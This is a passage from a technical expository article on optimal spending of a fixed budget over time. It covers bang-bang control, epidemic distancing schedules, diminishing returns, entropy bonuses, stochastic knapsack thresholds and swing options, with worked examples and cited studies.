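The best start date depends on the state of the epidemic. With a tenth as many infections at the start, the epidemic would take almost six days longer to peak, and the government should wait those extra days. It would still act when the susceptible share reaches one third. When distancing can reduce transmission but not stop it, the government should start before the threshold and finish after it. In a second example, with β = 0.9, a cap of 0.5 and a budget of 10, the best 20-day period starts on day 8.5.

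This plan is optimal only for the objective used in the model. It lets 30% of the population be ill at once, which could overwhelm hospitals. Several of the studies that Bliman and colleagues review limit or minimise the peak instead.

A single interval may also not be optimal if the disease changes. If β jumps once on a known date, for example because a new variant takes over, the best plan has at most two intervals. The jump changes the number of infections that a day of distancing prevents, so φ jumps too. If the plan has two separate intervals, the first ends on that date when β falls, and the second begins on that date when β rises.

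Bliman and colleagues give examples with γ = 0.15, a cap of 0.8, a budget of 35 and a change in β on day 50. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the government should distance from day 19.7 to day 50, stop, and use the rest of the budget from day 55.6. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it should save the whole budget and start on day 58.1. When β changes several times, they expect at most one interval of distancing between successive changes, but have not proved it.

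### What the principle leaves open

Pontryagin's principle gives necessary conditions, which every optimal plan meets but other plans may meet too. Loewen explains that a complete list of the plans that meet them will include the best one, if a best one exists, but that choosing it may take more work.

Suppose that a firm has ten weeks, a cap of 1 a week and a budget of 5. Money spent in the first five weeks trains staff, and training has increasing returns, so spending x on it earns x². Money spent in the last five weeks earns 4 per unit. Three plans pass the test:

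- Spend nothing on training. The first unit of training would add almost nothing, so λ can be anything from 0 to 4. The payoff is 20.
- Spend 2 on training. A little more training would then earn 4 per unit, the same as later spending, so φ is zero throughout. The payoff is 16.
- Spend all 5 on training. The last unit earns at a rate of 10, so λ can be anything from 4 to 10. The payoff is 25.

The first plan satisfies the principle's conditions because they cover only small changes, and a little training is not worth buying. The second is the worst way to use the whole budget. The conditions are sufficient for optimality when the state changes linearly and the payoff is linear or has diminishing returns, as in the advertising example, because a small change can then improve any plan that isn't the best.

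The principle can also be uninformative. Its full statement multiplies the payoff by a constant that is either 1 or 0. If only 0 works, the conditions do not depend on the payoff, so they cannot help to maximise it. In *Conditions for Normality of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Tits, Absil and Tits (2026) study problems in which a single control must bring a linear system to a prescribed final state, with an objective that is linear in the state and the control. They prove that 1 works if all the system's eigenvalues are real, meaning that the system does not oscillate by itself. Only 0 works for some systems that do oscillate.

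The multiplier on the payoff cannot be zero in a spending problem where the agent has a positive budget and may finish in any state. Bliman and colleagues use the same argument for the epidemic. If that multiplier were zero, p would be zero throughout and φ would equal −λ. Under the principle, the multipliers cannot all be zero, so λ would be positive and the agent would never spend. But the agent would then have budget left over, which would require λ to be zero, a contradiction.

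The principle also does not limit the number of switches; any limit has to come from how the state changes. In a linear system with real eigenvalues, the costate is a sum of exponentials, and a sum of n exponentials with different real rates crosses zero at most n − 1 times. Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross's limit on reversals has the same form. A system that oscillates has no such limit. For example, to make a swing go as high as possible by pushing only forwards, a person should push once per cycle, so the number of pushes grows with the time available.

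Eshghi, Preciado and colleagues (2017), in *Spread, Then Target, and Advertise in Waves*, needed an extra argument of this kind for an election campaign with a fixed budget and several advertising channels. In their model, voters also move gradually towards the opinions of their contacts. At any moment, the best plan uses each channel at its maximum rate or not at all, and advertising comes in waves, with pauses that let opinions spread. By combining the principle with facts about networks, they prove that the number of switches is below a limit usually much smaller than the number of voters. When the final payoff is proportional to opinions, they also identify the best channels, which are those with the greatest total reach for their cost early in the campaign and those that reach likely voters close to the election.

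Some optimal plans switch infinitely often in a finite time. In a problem that Fuller posed in the early 1960s, a controller pushes an object back and forth to bring it to rest at a target while keeping its squared distance from the target small over time. Each push is shorter than the one before by a constant ratio, and the controller makes infinitely many pushes before the object stops. Ivanov, Krastanov and Ribarska, in *On the Regularity of the Extremal Controls*, cite a result by Kupka from the mid-1980s that this behaviour, known as chattering, is structurally stable in systems with enough dimensions, meaning that small changes to the problem do not remove it.

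When the number of switches is finite and the order of the phases is known, only the switching times remain to be found. In *The Switch Point Algorithm*, Aghaee and Hager (2021) treat the payoff as a function of those times and improve them step by step. In a bang-bang problem that is linear in the spending rate, the effect of moving a switch slightly is the switching function at that moment multiplied by the jump in spending. One calculation forwards in time and one backwards give this effect for every switch.

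The method needs a good initial guess about the order of the phases. Aghaee and Hager suggest checking the answer by testing the principle between the switches, which can reveal a missing switch. They also suggest a second-order test for a local optimum. In the training example, this test would reject the plan worth 16 but not the plan worth 20, which is a local optimum. To reject the plan worth 20, the firm has to compare its payoff with 25.

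## Conditions under which spending becomes gradual

All-or-nothing spending is optimal when each unit spent in a period earns the same return and the agent wants the largest total payoff. Changing these assumptions can make gradual spending optimal. An agent facing diminishing returns does better by spreading its budget over more periods, although increasing returns still favor concentrated spending. Spending can become gradual even when each unit has a constant effect, for example when the agent wants to lower a peak or when training rewards randomness.

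### Diminishing returns

Suppose spending u in a period of the six-period example earns r√u instead of ru. The first hundredth of a unit then earns a tenth of r, and each further hundredth earns less. With the same cap of 1 and budget of 2.5, the best plan funds every period. The last column below gives the marginal return, the gain per unit from spending slightly more.

| Return r | Best plan, payoff ru | Best plan, payoff r√u | Marginal return, r/(2√u) |
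|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.77 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

The exchange argument explains the equal values. With diminishing returns, the gain from moving budget between two periods shrinks as the money moves, and the agent should stop when their marginal returns are equal. If f(u) is the payoff from spending u in a period and f′(u) is the marginal return, an optimal plan therefore has

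- f′(u) = λ where spending is between zero and the cap,
- f′(u) ≥ λ where spending is at the cap, and
- f′(u) ≤ λ where spending is zero.

Without the cap, optimal spending in the period with return 9 would be 1.15 units. The cap limits it to 1, so the marginal return in that period stays above the shadow price of 3.98.

With diminishing returns, the optimal policy is still a threshold rule, but it applies to small slices of spending instead of whole periods. Within a period, each slice earns less than the one before it, and the agent buys every slice that earns more than λ. With constant returns, all the slices in a period earn the same amount, which gives the original all-or-nothing rule.

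Every period gets some money in this example because the square root has infinite slope at zero. With a payoff of r ln(1 + u), the slope at zero is only r. The best plan for this payoff puts 1, 0.13, 0.97, 0, 0.41 and 0 into the six periods, in the order of the table. The periods with returns 2 and 1 get nothing because their returns are below the shadow price of 3.56.

Slight curvature changes the plan much less. If the payoff is ru^0.9, the best plan is 1, 0.05, 1, 0, 0.45 and 0 to two decimal places, which is close to the original. Even with the square root, the original plan does fairly well, earning 19.54 compared with 20.94 for the best plan and 18.07 for even spending.

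Rising costs have the same effect as diminishing returns. If an activity at level a uses a² units of budget, spending u buys a level of √u. In *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, Britton and Leskelä (2022) find, like Bliman and colleagues, that a single full-strength lockdown minimises total infections when cost is proportional to strength. But they note that the true cost to society may not be proportional. If a lockdown twice as strict costs more than twice as much, a longer and milder one could be better.

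### Increasing returns

With a payoff of ru², each further unit earns more than the last, so the payoff is convex (its graph bends upwards). A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. If two periods are partly funded, moving money between them in at least one direction raises the total, and the gain grows as more is moved. The best plan is therefore at a corner again. In the example, it is the original plan, now worth 17.25.

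But the agent can no longer find the best corner by small improvements and has to consider moving large amounts at once. Suppose it fully funds the periods with returns 4 and 2 and half-funds the one with return 1, for a payoff of 6.25. Any small transfer lowers the payoff, because the first small amount spent in an unfunded period earns almost nothing.

*The existence of optimal bang-bang controls for GMxB contracts* (Azimzadeh and Forsyth, 2015) uses convexity to prove a similar result for annuities with guaranteed benefits. In one such contract, a customer pays an insurer a lump sum, which goes into a risky investment account. Each year the customer may withdraw a fixed percentage of a separate guaranteed balance, even if the investment account is empty. The customer pays a penalty for withdrawing more and earns a bonus for withdrawing nothing. The insurer wants to know what the contract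 would cost if the customer made the choices most expensive to the insurer.

The customer could choose any amount from nothing to the whole account, but Azimzadeh and Forsyth prove that three choices are enough: withdraw nothing, withdraw exactly the contract amount, or close the account. The theorem has these conditions:

- The contract's value just after a withdrawal is bounded, convex in the two balances, and never lower when a balance is higher.
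- The range of possible withdrawals divides into finitely many pieces. On each piece, the cash paid out and the balances left behind are convex functions of the customer's choice.
- The pieces are the same whatever the balances are.

The total value of a withdrawal is then convex on each piece, so the best choice is at an end of some piece. This contract has two pieces that meet at the contract amount, so the best choice is the lowest possible amount, the contract amount, or the highest possible amount. A change in terms partway through the range can therefore make an intermediate amount optimal without making spending gradual.

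The value must also remain convex from year to year. Azimzadeh and Forsyth work backwards from the end of the contract, when its value is zero, and show that withdrawals and market movements preserve convexity. In a numerical example with a 65-year-old customer, they searched the whole range of withdrawals by computer and found only the three predicted amounts to be optimal. The customer should take the contract amount when the guaranteed balance is much larger than the investment account. When the investment account is much larger, the customer should usually close it, unless the guarantee is about to rise to match the account.

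A related contract is an exception. Its customers may withdraw a fixed number of dollars a year without penalty, and each withdrawal reduces the guarantee by the amount withdrawn. A customer who withdraws a given fraction of the guarantee receives more cash if the guarantee is larger, but loses a share of everything above the fixed sum to the penalty. These diminishing returns remove the convexity. In Azimzadeh and Forsyth's example, the penalty falls from 8% in the first year to 3% in the sixth and then disappears. The theorem covers withdrawals from the sixth anniversary onwards, but not those on the first five.

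### Singular arcs

Gradual spending can also be optimal when payoffs are linear in the spending rate. This can happen on a singular arc, a stretch of time during which the switching function φ, the net value of a unit of spending, stays at zero. Pontryagin's principle then does not determine the spending rate. One example is the middle phase of Goddard's rocket problem, in which speed stays matched to altitude.

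The rate has to keep φ at zero, and this requirement usually determines it. If φ is zero throughout an interval, so are all its derivatives with respect to time. The analyst differentiates φ until u appears, then solves for u. Ramesh, Drummond and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Arcs in Optimal Control*, give an example in which a force u between −1 and 1 pushes an object with position x and velocity v. The aim is to minimise the total of ½(x² + v²) over five seconds. The costates p and q of position and velocity follow dp/dt = −x and dq/dt = −v − p, and the switching function is q. On a singular arc:

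1. q = 0, so dq/dt = 0 and p = −v.
2. Differentiating again gives −u + x = 0.
3. Therefore u = x.

The force varies smoothly with position instead of jumping between its limits. Other problems need more differentiations before the rate appears. At least four are needed in *L¹-Minimization for Mechanical Systems* (2015), which studies plans that minimize total control effort. The rate can then take any value between zero and its maximum.

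These calculations do not prove that an arc is optimal. The poor training plan in the previous section, for example, kept φ at zero throughout. A further test, the Kelley condition, can rule out some arcs by checking the sign of u's effect on the derivative in which u first appears.

Small changes in the rate on a singular arc barely affect the objective, which makes the arc hard to compute. When Ramesh and colleagues solved their example with a standard numerical method, the force fluctuated widely, while a second method gave a smooth force. When simulated, the two solutions had almost the same objective values, 0.37775 and 0.37770, compared with a true minimum of 0.37699. The fluctuations can still matter in practice, since in a fast-charging battery, for instance, they could generate heat and speed up wear.

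Rapid switching can also approximate a gradual plan. In their proof, Britton and Leskelä divide time into short intervals and replace the gradual distancing in each one with a burst at the cap that uses the same budget. As the intervals get shorter, the course of the epidemic approaches the one under the gradual plan. This works because distancing has a proportional effect on transmission at each moment. It would fail with diminishing returns, because a burst would then reduce transmission less than steady distancing that uses the same budget.

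### Lowering a peak

Suppose a clinic expects 90, 40, 70, 20, 50 and 10 patients on six days. It can send 60 of them elsewhere, but at most 50 on any one day. If it wants to treat as few patients as possible in total, it can send away any 60 within that daily cap. If it wants the busiest day to be as quiet as possible, it should send away 40 on the first day and 20 on the third, which leaves 50 patients on each. Both numbers are below the daily cap. Sending away 50 on the first day and 10 on the third would leave 60 patients on the third.

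When the objective is a sum, the agent can value spending on each day separately. A peak depends only on the worst day, so spending on that day helps until another day is equally bad, and the agent must then lower both to reduce the peak further. The clinic's problem is still a linear program that minimises a ceiling on every day, but the ceiling adds one constraint per day, so the earlier limit of one partly funded period no longer applies.

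Molina and Rapaport (2022), in *An optimal feedback control that minimizes the epidemic peak*, solve the same kind of problem for an epidemic. They keep the model and the budget B from the previous section, but they minimise the largest share infected at once instead of the number of people ever infected. The best plan has three phases:

1. Do nothing until the infected share reaches a chosen level.
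2. Hold it at that level until the susceptible share S falls to the herd immunity threshold, γ/β.
3. Do nothing more, because infections now decline without distancing.

In the second phase, new infections β(1 − u)SI must equal recoveries γI, so

u = 1 − γ/(βS).

Stronger distancing would use budget without lowering the peak, because infections have already reached that level, and weaker distancing would let the peak rise. As more people become immune, the required distancing falls smoothly to zero. It never exceeds 1 − γ/β, which is two thirds if each infected person would at first infect three others.

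The lowest achievable peak is the uncontrolled peak divided by 1 + γB. A budget that could stop all transmission for one average infectious period (1/γ days) therefore halves the peak, and twice that budget cuts it to a third of its uncontrolled level. In the previous section's first example, infections last five days on average and the budget is 28, so the peak falls from 30% of the population to 4.6%. The government cuts transmission by 64% on about day 10, then relaxes the restrictions over the next 66 days.

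Pontryagin's principle does not apply directly to this objective, because a maximum over time is neither a sum over time nor a function of the final state. Molina and Rapaport instead compare how much of the budget each plan uses. They draw each plan as a path on a graph of infected people against susceptible people. When fewer people are infected, the susceptible share takes longer to fall to the threshold, so the government has to keep restrictions in place for longer. They use Green's theorem to write the difference in budget use between two paths as an integral over the area between them, and show that any plan with a lower peak would exceed the budget.

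*Optimal synthesis for a class of L∞ optimal control problems* (Molina and Rapaport, 2023) extends the proof to other systems with two state variables. One is a population of bacteria feeding on a limited nutrient, where the budget is spent on keeping the bacteria away from their food. The best plan is again to do nothing, then hold the population constant, then do nothing.

Britton and Leskelä compare the two objectives for the same epidemic, with a budget of 15 and a cap of 0.75. The percentages in the second column are shares of the people who were susceptible at the start.

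| Plan | Ever infected | Peak infected at once |
|---|---|---|
| No distancing | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Distancing at the cap for 20 days from day 23.6 | 75.8% | 28.9% |
| Holding infections level for 36.6 days from day 17.0 | 84.3% | 7.5% |

The all-or-nothing plan prevents more infections in total than the gradual plan but hardly lowers the peak, which the gradual plan cuts by three quarters. The government's choice of objective therefore determines the timing and strength of distancing.

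A government can also combine the two aims by minimising total infections on a limited budget while keeping the number infected at once under a ceiling. *Optimal control for a SIR model with limited hospitalised patients* (2024) studies this problem and finds that, if the ceiling matters, the best plan holds infections at the ceiling and then uses a single interval of stronger distancing. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) studies the policy of applying just enough restriction to stay under a ceiling when people also change their behaviour in response to the epidemic. It is not yet known whether that policy is still optimal.

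Whether spending is gradual also depends on the form of the budget. Molina and Rapaport contrast their plan with one by Morris and co-workers, who limited the number of days of distancing but not its strength. Under that limit, the best plan holds infections level for a time and finishes with a complete stop, since stronger measures use no more of the budget. Infections later rise to a second peak as high as the first.

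### Rewarding randomness

Reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a policy's choices are, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. Suppose that an action uses c units of budget and earns an extra reward r, which equals its return when c is 1. A policy takes the action with probability q. If the shadow price is λ and the entropy bonus has weight τ, the policy should maximise

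q(r − λc) + τ[−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

The expression in square brackets is the entropy. It is zero when the choice is certain and highest when q is one half. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

r − λc = τ ln(q/(1 − q)), so q = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − λc)/τ)).

The probability of spending, q, rises smoothly with the reward r. When τ is small, q is close to 1 if r exceeds λc and close to 0 if r is below it, which is almost the original threshold rule. When τ is large compared with the gap between r and λc, q is close to 1/2.

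With a budget, however, λ also depends on τ. Suppose that the agent in the six-period example must spend either 1 or nothing in each period and may spend 2.5 on average over many runs. Choosing λ to meet that limit gives these probabilities of spending:

| τ | λ | r = 9 | r = 7 | r = 5 | r = 4 | r = 2 | r = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.5 |
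| 1 | 5.32 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 8.09 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 12.8 |

As τ increases further, every probability approaches 2.5/6, or about 0.42, so a strong entropy bonus replaces the threshold rule with even spending on average. Each run still spends 1 or nothing in each period, so spending looks gradual only when averaged over many runs.

If the agent can choose any rate up to the cap U, spending becomes gradual in individual runs too. The agent draws its rate u at random between zero and U, with a probability density proportional to exp((r − λ)u/τ). When the return r equals the shadow price λ, all rates are equally likely.

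Gao, Xu and Zhou (2020), in *State-Dependent Temperature Control for Langevin Diffusions*, derive a distribution of this form for an algorithm that searches for a function's lowest point. The algorithm moves downhill, with random noise added to help it escape shallow valleys. The best noise level switches between its lowest and highest permitted values, so a tiny error in the calculation can select the wrong one. Gao and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus. In a test on a function with two valleys, starting in the shallower one, their method found the deeper valley in fewer steps than three other algorithms, although each run needed more computation.

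The loss from smoothing disappears as the bonus shrinks. Tang, Zhang and Zhou (2021) prove in *Exploratory HJB equations and their convergence* that, in this problem, the best achievable value with the bonus approaches the value without it at a rate of τ ln(1/τ).

Some methods favour a particular policy instead of maximum randomness. *Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* (2026) uses a penalty on relative entropy, which measures how far the agent's distribution of actions departs from a reference distribution. If the reference policy takes the action with probability q₀, the same calculation gives

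q/(1 − q) = [q₀/(1 − q₀)] exp((r − λc)/τ).

With λ fixed, a large τ now moves the probability of spending towards q₀ instead of one half. A cautious reference policy therefore makes spending less likely at every level of return, so λ has to fall for the agent to use the same budget.

### Penalties on changes in spending

The original six-period plan starts and stops spending three times. Suppose there is a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of change in the rate, including changes from zero at the start and to zero at the end. The rate changes by 5 units in total, so the plan earns 18.5 − 2.5 = 16. If the agent moves the last half unit from the period with return 5 to the one with return 4, it spends 1, 0.5 and 1 in the first three periods and then stops. This plan earns 18 before the penalty, but the rate changes by only 3 units, so it earns 18 − 1.5 = 16.5 after the penalty.

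In continuous time, penalizing the square of spending's rate of change makes the penalty for a sudden jump infinite, so spending has to rise and fall gradually. Ramesh and colleagues note that engineers often penalize the size of a control or its rate of change to suppress fluctuations on singular arcs. The penalty's weight is difficult to choose because the fluctuations remain if it is too small and the plan loses too much of its payoff if it is too large. A designer can also add a curved penalty to prevent bursts of spending.

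| Original assumption | Change | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Constant return per unit | Diminishing returns | Marginal returns are equal wherever spending is between zero and the cap |
| Constant return per unit | Increasing returns | All or nothing, with at most one partly funded period |
| Switching function is zero only at isolated instants | It stays at zero for an interval | An intermediate rate that keeps it there |
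| Objective is a total | Objective is to lower a peak | In the epidemic, nothing, then just enough to hold infections level, then nothing |
| No reward for randomness | Entropy bonus | Probability of spending rises smoothly with the return |
| Free changes in the rate | Cost proportional to each change | Fewer or smaller changes |
| Free changes in the rate | Cost rises with the square of the rate of change | Gradual increases and decreases |

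## Saving budget for rare, high-return moments

Now suppose the agent knows only the odds of each return in advance. It sees a period's return when the period begins, and must decide whether to spend or wait before seeing the next one. Unspent budget then has value because a better opportunity may come. The agent should still follow a threshold rule, but the threshold changes with the remaining time and budget.

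### Working backwards from the deadline

We measure the budget in units of the rate cap, so the agent can spend at most one unit per period, and assume that returns in different periods are independent. Let Vₙ(b) be the highest average payoff the agent can get with n periods and b units of budget left. With no periods left, V₀(b) = 0, because unspent budget is worthless after the deadline.

Now put one more period in front of those n. The agent sees its return, r. If it spends a unit, it earns r and continues with b − 1 units. If it waits, it continues with b. Therefore

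Vₙ₊₁(b) = E[max(r + Vₙ(b − 1), Vₙ(b))],

where E is the average over the possible returns. This is a dynamic programme: V₀ gives V₁, V₁ gives V₂, and so on back to the first period. Spending is the better choice when

r > λₙ(b), where λₙ(b) = Vₙ(b) − Vₙ(b − 1).

The threshold λₙ(b) is how much a unit of budget would add to the payoff later if the agent saved it. It is still a shadow price, but it now depends on both time and budget.

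### One unit and ten periods

An agent has one unit of budget and ten periods. In each period the return is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1, so the average return is 1.9. An agent that spends the whole unit immediately earns 1.9 on average. An agent that spends a tenth of a unit in every period has the same average, but its payoff varies less from run to run.

With n periods left, the best plan earns 10 unless all n returns turn out to be 1, so

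Vₙ(1) = 10 − 9 × 0.9ⁿ.

In the first period, the agent compares the return with V₉(1), which is 6.51. It should spend if the return is 10 and wait if it is 1. The same rule applies until the last period, when an unspent unit would be worth nothing, so the agent spends it whatever the return. With this plan, the agent gets 10 in 65% of runs and 1 in the other 35%, for an average of 6.86.

The option value of budget is the expected gain from keeping a unit for a better opportunity. If an agent sees a return of 1 in the first period, its expected return from waiting is 6.51, so the option value is 6.51 − 1 = 5.51. This value comes entirely from the spread of returns, since an agent that always faced a return of 1.9 would gain nothing by waiting. It is greater when good opportunities are rarer and larger. If the return were 91 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 1, the average would still be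 1.9, but the expected return from waiting would be 9.61. About 90% of runs would still end with a return of 1, so someone who saw only a few runs might well conclude that waiting was a mistake.

The value of a unit of budget was constant when the agent knew all the returns, but here it is constant only on average. It is 6.86 before the first return appears, then rises to 10 with probability 0.1 or falls to 6.51 with probability 0.9, which again averages 6.86.

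The 6.86 assumes a pathwise budget, under which no run may spend more than one unit. If only expected spending is limited to one unit, the agent can spend on every 10 it meets. Ten periods contain one 10 on average, so this plan meets the limit and earns 10 on average. It spends nothing in 35% of runs and more than one unit in 26%. The agent can use any fixed threshold between 1 and 10, regardless of the time or its past spending. Under a pathwise budget, the best rule depends on both, so a policy has to observe them to follow it.

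### How the threshold moves

With only two possible returns, the agent's decisions hardly show the threshold moving. Suppose instead that every return between 0 and 10 is equally likely. These are the lowest returns at which the agent should spend:

| Periods left after this one | With 1 unit | With 2 units | With 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.50 | 7.57 | 6.69 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 6.34 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.95 | 5.00 | 3.05 |
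| 2 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances remain to find a better return. It is also lower when the agent has more budget, because the last unit would go to a worse opportunity. Once the agent has as many units as periods left, including the current one, it should accept any return.

Within a single run, the threshold falls as time passes and rises when the agent spends. An agent with two units and nine later periods has a threshold of 7.57. In the next period, the threshold falls to 7.35 if the agent waits, but rises to 8.36 if it spends a unit, because it then has only one left.

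This pattern does not depend on the equal odds. Consider what an extra unit, the b-th, is worth when n + 1 periods remain:

- If the current return is above λₙ(b − 1), the agent spends a unit now with or without the extra one. The extra unit stays in the budget, where it is worth λₙ(b − 1).
- If the return is below λₙ(b), the agent waits in either case, and the extra unit is worth λₙ(b).
- If the return is between the two, the agent spends only because it has the extra unit, which therefore earns r.

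So λₙ₊₁(b) is an average of numbers between λₙ(b) and λₙ(b − 1). The threshold therefore never rises after waiting or falls after spending. The argument uses only the current period's odds, so the odds may differ from one period to the next. *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand* (Lu, 2018) proves these properties for a seller with a fixed stock who receives requests for single items at randomly varying prices. Airlines and hotels have this problem, and their demand changes a lot as the date of the flight or stay approaches.

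The assumption that returns are independent matters more. If a return of 1 today makes a 10 less likely tomorrow, waiting is worth less than the formula implies, and the agent has to use past returns to predict later ones. An agent that doesn't know the odds has to spend some of its budget learning them, as the next section discusses.

### Opportunities of different sizes

Real opportunities often need different amounts of budget. Kleywegt and Papastavrou (1998), in *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, study a version in which items arrive independently at random times, at a constant average rate. Each item has a size and a reward. The agent knows their joint distribution in advance but learns the actual values only when the item arrives, and must then accept or reject it. Penalties for each rejection and for waiting are subtracted from the agent's total reward. The agent can also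 stop at any time and collect a final reward that may depend on the remaining capacity.

The model came from road haulage. A manager has a lorry with limited space, customers call with loads, and at some point the lorry has to leave. Kleywegt and Papastavrou also apply it to selling assets and choosing investment projects.

Kleywegt and Papastavrou (1998) assume that all items have the same size and derive optimal policies for several cost structures and time horizons, with explicit formulas in special cases. In *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Random Sized Items* (2001), they allow sizes to vary and prove that, with or without a deadline, an optimal policy combines a threshold for accepting items with a rule for when to stop. According to Kleywegt's dissertation, *Dynamic and stochastic models with freight distribution applications*, the manager typically needs to consider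 stopping only right after accepting a load.

If rejection carries no penalty and capacity costs nothing to hold, the agent should accept an item of size q and reward R when

R > Vₙ(b) − Vₙ(b − q).

The right-hand side is the value of the capacity the item would use. When q is 1, this equals the earlier threshold. For larger items, the agent has to value the whole block of capacity, because its units may not all be worth the same.

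When items differ in size, an agent with more budget may also require a higher reward to accept an item. Suppose that every later item needs two units and earns 10, and that enough of them are certain to come. An item that needs one unit arrives now. An agent with one unit should accept any positive reward for it, since one unit is useless for the later items. An agent with two units should refuse anything below 10, because accepting would leave too little for a later item. An agent with three units can accept and still have two left, so it should again accept any positive reward. Lu gives an example with two prices and orders of one to four items in which the regular pattern fails similarly.

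The exact thresholds can take a lot of computation, and simpler rules often do nearly as well. For two classes of customer, Lu proposes accepting only the higher price until either a set date arrives or the stock reaches a set level, and then accepting both prices. In simulations, rules of this type came close to the best possible revenue.

Arlotto and Xie (2018), in *Logarithmic Regret in the Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Equal Rewards*, measure how much an agent loses by not knowing the future. All items in their model earn the same and only their sizes vary, so the agent should accept the small ones. At each step, their policy sets a maximum size so that the capacity it expects to use equals the remaining capacity divided by the expected number of remaining items. With 100 items, sizes spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a capacity of 1, the first cutoff is 0.14. An agent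 that could see every size in advance would fit in at most about 14 items on average. Arlotto and Xie prove that, for a wide class of size distributions, their policy falls short of such an agent by an amount that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of periods.

Their policy is all or nothing for each item, yet its expected spending at each step follows an even schedule for the remaining capacity. When good opportunities arrive at a steady rate, a threshold rule can therefore look like pacing if spending is averaged over many runs. A single run would show the difference, because the agent rejects some items and accepts others in full.

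The loss from not knowing the future can also be zero. In the ten-period example, an agent that knew all the returns in advance would earn the same 6.86 on average, because it would take a 10 if there was one and otherwise a 1, just as the waiting agent does. When every return between 0 and 10 is equally likely, an agent with one unit to spend earns 8.61 on average by waiting, compared with 9.09 if it knew the returns in advance.

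### Swing options

The dynamic programme above let the agent spend either one unit or none. An agent that could spend half a unit might hedge by spending some now in case nothing better comes and keeping some in case something does. Research on energy contracts shows when such a hedge can be worthwhile.

A swing option gives its holder the right to buy gas or electricity at an agreed price every day for, say, a month. The contract sets a minimum and a maximum for each day's purchase and for the total. Each day the holder sees the market price and chooses how much to buy. The return on a unit is the market price minus the agreed price, so it can be negative. A holder who has bought too little near the end may have to buy at a loss to reach the minimum total.

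Bardou, Bouthemy and Pagès (2007), in *When are Swing options bang-bang and how to use it?*, first put the contract into a standard form. They subtract the minimum that the holder must buy each day and divide the rest by the daily range, so that each day's choice lies between 0 and 1. If a 30-day contract requires between 2 and 6 megawatt-hours a day, the compulsory purchases total 60 megawatt-hours and the daily range is 4. A total limit of 100 then becomes (100 − 60)/4 = 10, and a limit of 102 becomes 10.5.

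They then prove that if the minimum and maximum totals in this form are both whole numbers, some optimal plan buys either 0 or 1 every day. Returns need only have finite averages and be unaffected by the holder's purchases. They may follow trends, depend on their whole history or become more volatile over time. Uncertainty about returns is therefore not enough by itself to make gradual spending better.

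The proof works backwards from the end of the contract. Bardou and colleagues show that the value of the remaining contract is a piecewise linear function of the two remaining limits, and that the pieces meet only where a limit is a whole number or where the two limits differ by a whole number. Buying x today lowers both limits by x. If both start as whole numbers, they stay within one piece as x rises from 0 to 1, so the value of the remaining contract is linear in x. Today's payoff is also linear in x, so the sum of the two is highest when x is 0 or 1.

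If a limit is fractional, the line can bend somewhere between 0 and 1, and the best purchase may be at the bend. Bardou and colleagues work through all the cases for two periods. In a numerical example, a holder must buy at least 0.5 and at most 1 in total. Today's return is 1, and tomorrow's will be 4 or −4 with equal probability.

| Bought today | Payoff today | Average payoff tomorrow | Total |
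|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A holder who buys nothing today can earn 4 tomorrow but may have to buy half a unit at a loss of 2. Buying half a unit today meets the minimum at a profit and leaves the other half to use only if the return is good. Half a unit is the best choice only because the minimum is fractional. With a minimum of 0, the holder should wait, and with a minimum of 1, the holder should buy the whole unit today.

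A fractional maximum can have a similar effect without any minimum. With the same returns and a maximum of 1.5, the holder should buy 0.5 today and then 1 or nothing tomorrow. If tomorrow's return is negative, the holder will have made one partial purchase and left a whole unit of the allowance unused.

These exceptions arise only when returns can be negative. If every return is at least zero, Bardou and colleagues prove that some optimal plan uses the whole maximum and has at most one partial purchase in any run, whether or not the limits are whole numbers. The spending problem has positive returns and no minimum, so its solution keeps the same form when returns are random.

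In *Pricing Commodity Swing Options*, Daluiso, Nastasi and colleagues (2019) tested the theorem on a simulated contract for natural gas in May 2018. The holder could buy up to 1 megawatt-hour a day and at most 20 in total. The researchers compared versions with minimum total purchases of 12.5 and 12 megawatt-hours, and valued each version twice, once allowing any daily amount up to the limit and once allowing only the smallest or largest amount. One method estimated the value of waiting from simulated prices. Another used reinforcement learning to train a neural network whose inputs were the date, the gas price and the total bought so far.

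| Method | Minimum total | Any purchase | All or nothing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 12.5 | 7.97 | 7.76 |
| Simulation | 12 | 8.46 | 8.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.5 | 7.92 | 7.74 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 | 8.40 | 8.37 |

Each value has a standard error of 0.04. Banning intermediate purchases lowered the contract's value by 2 to 3% with the fractional minimum and made no measurable difference with the whole-number minimum. In the whole-number case, the trained network could choose any quantity and still learned to buy all or nothing. This is encouraging for the theory, although the task had only three inputs and Daluiso and colleagues kept the best of four training runs.

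### Spending at the deadline

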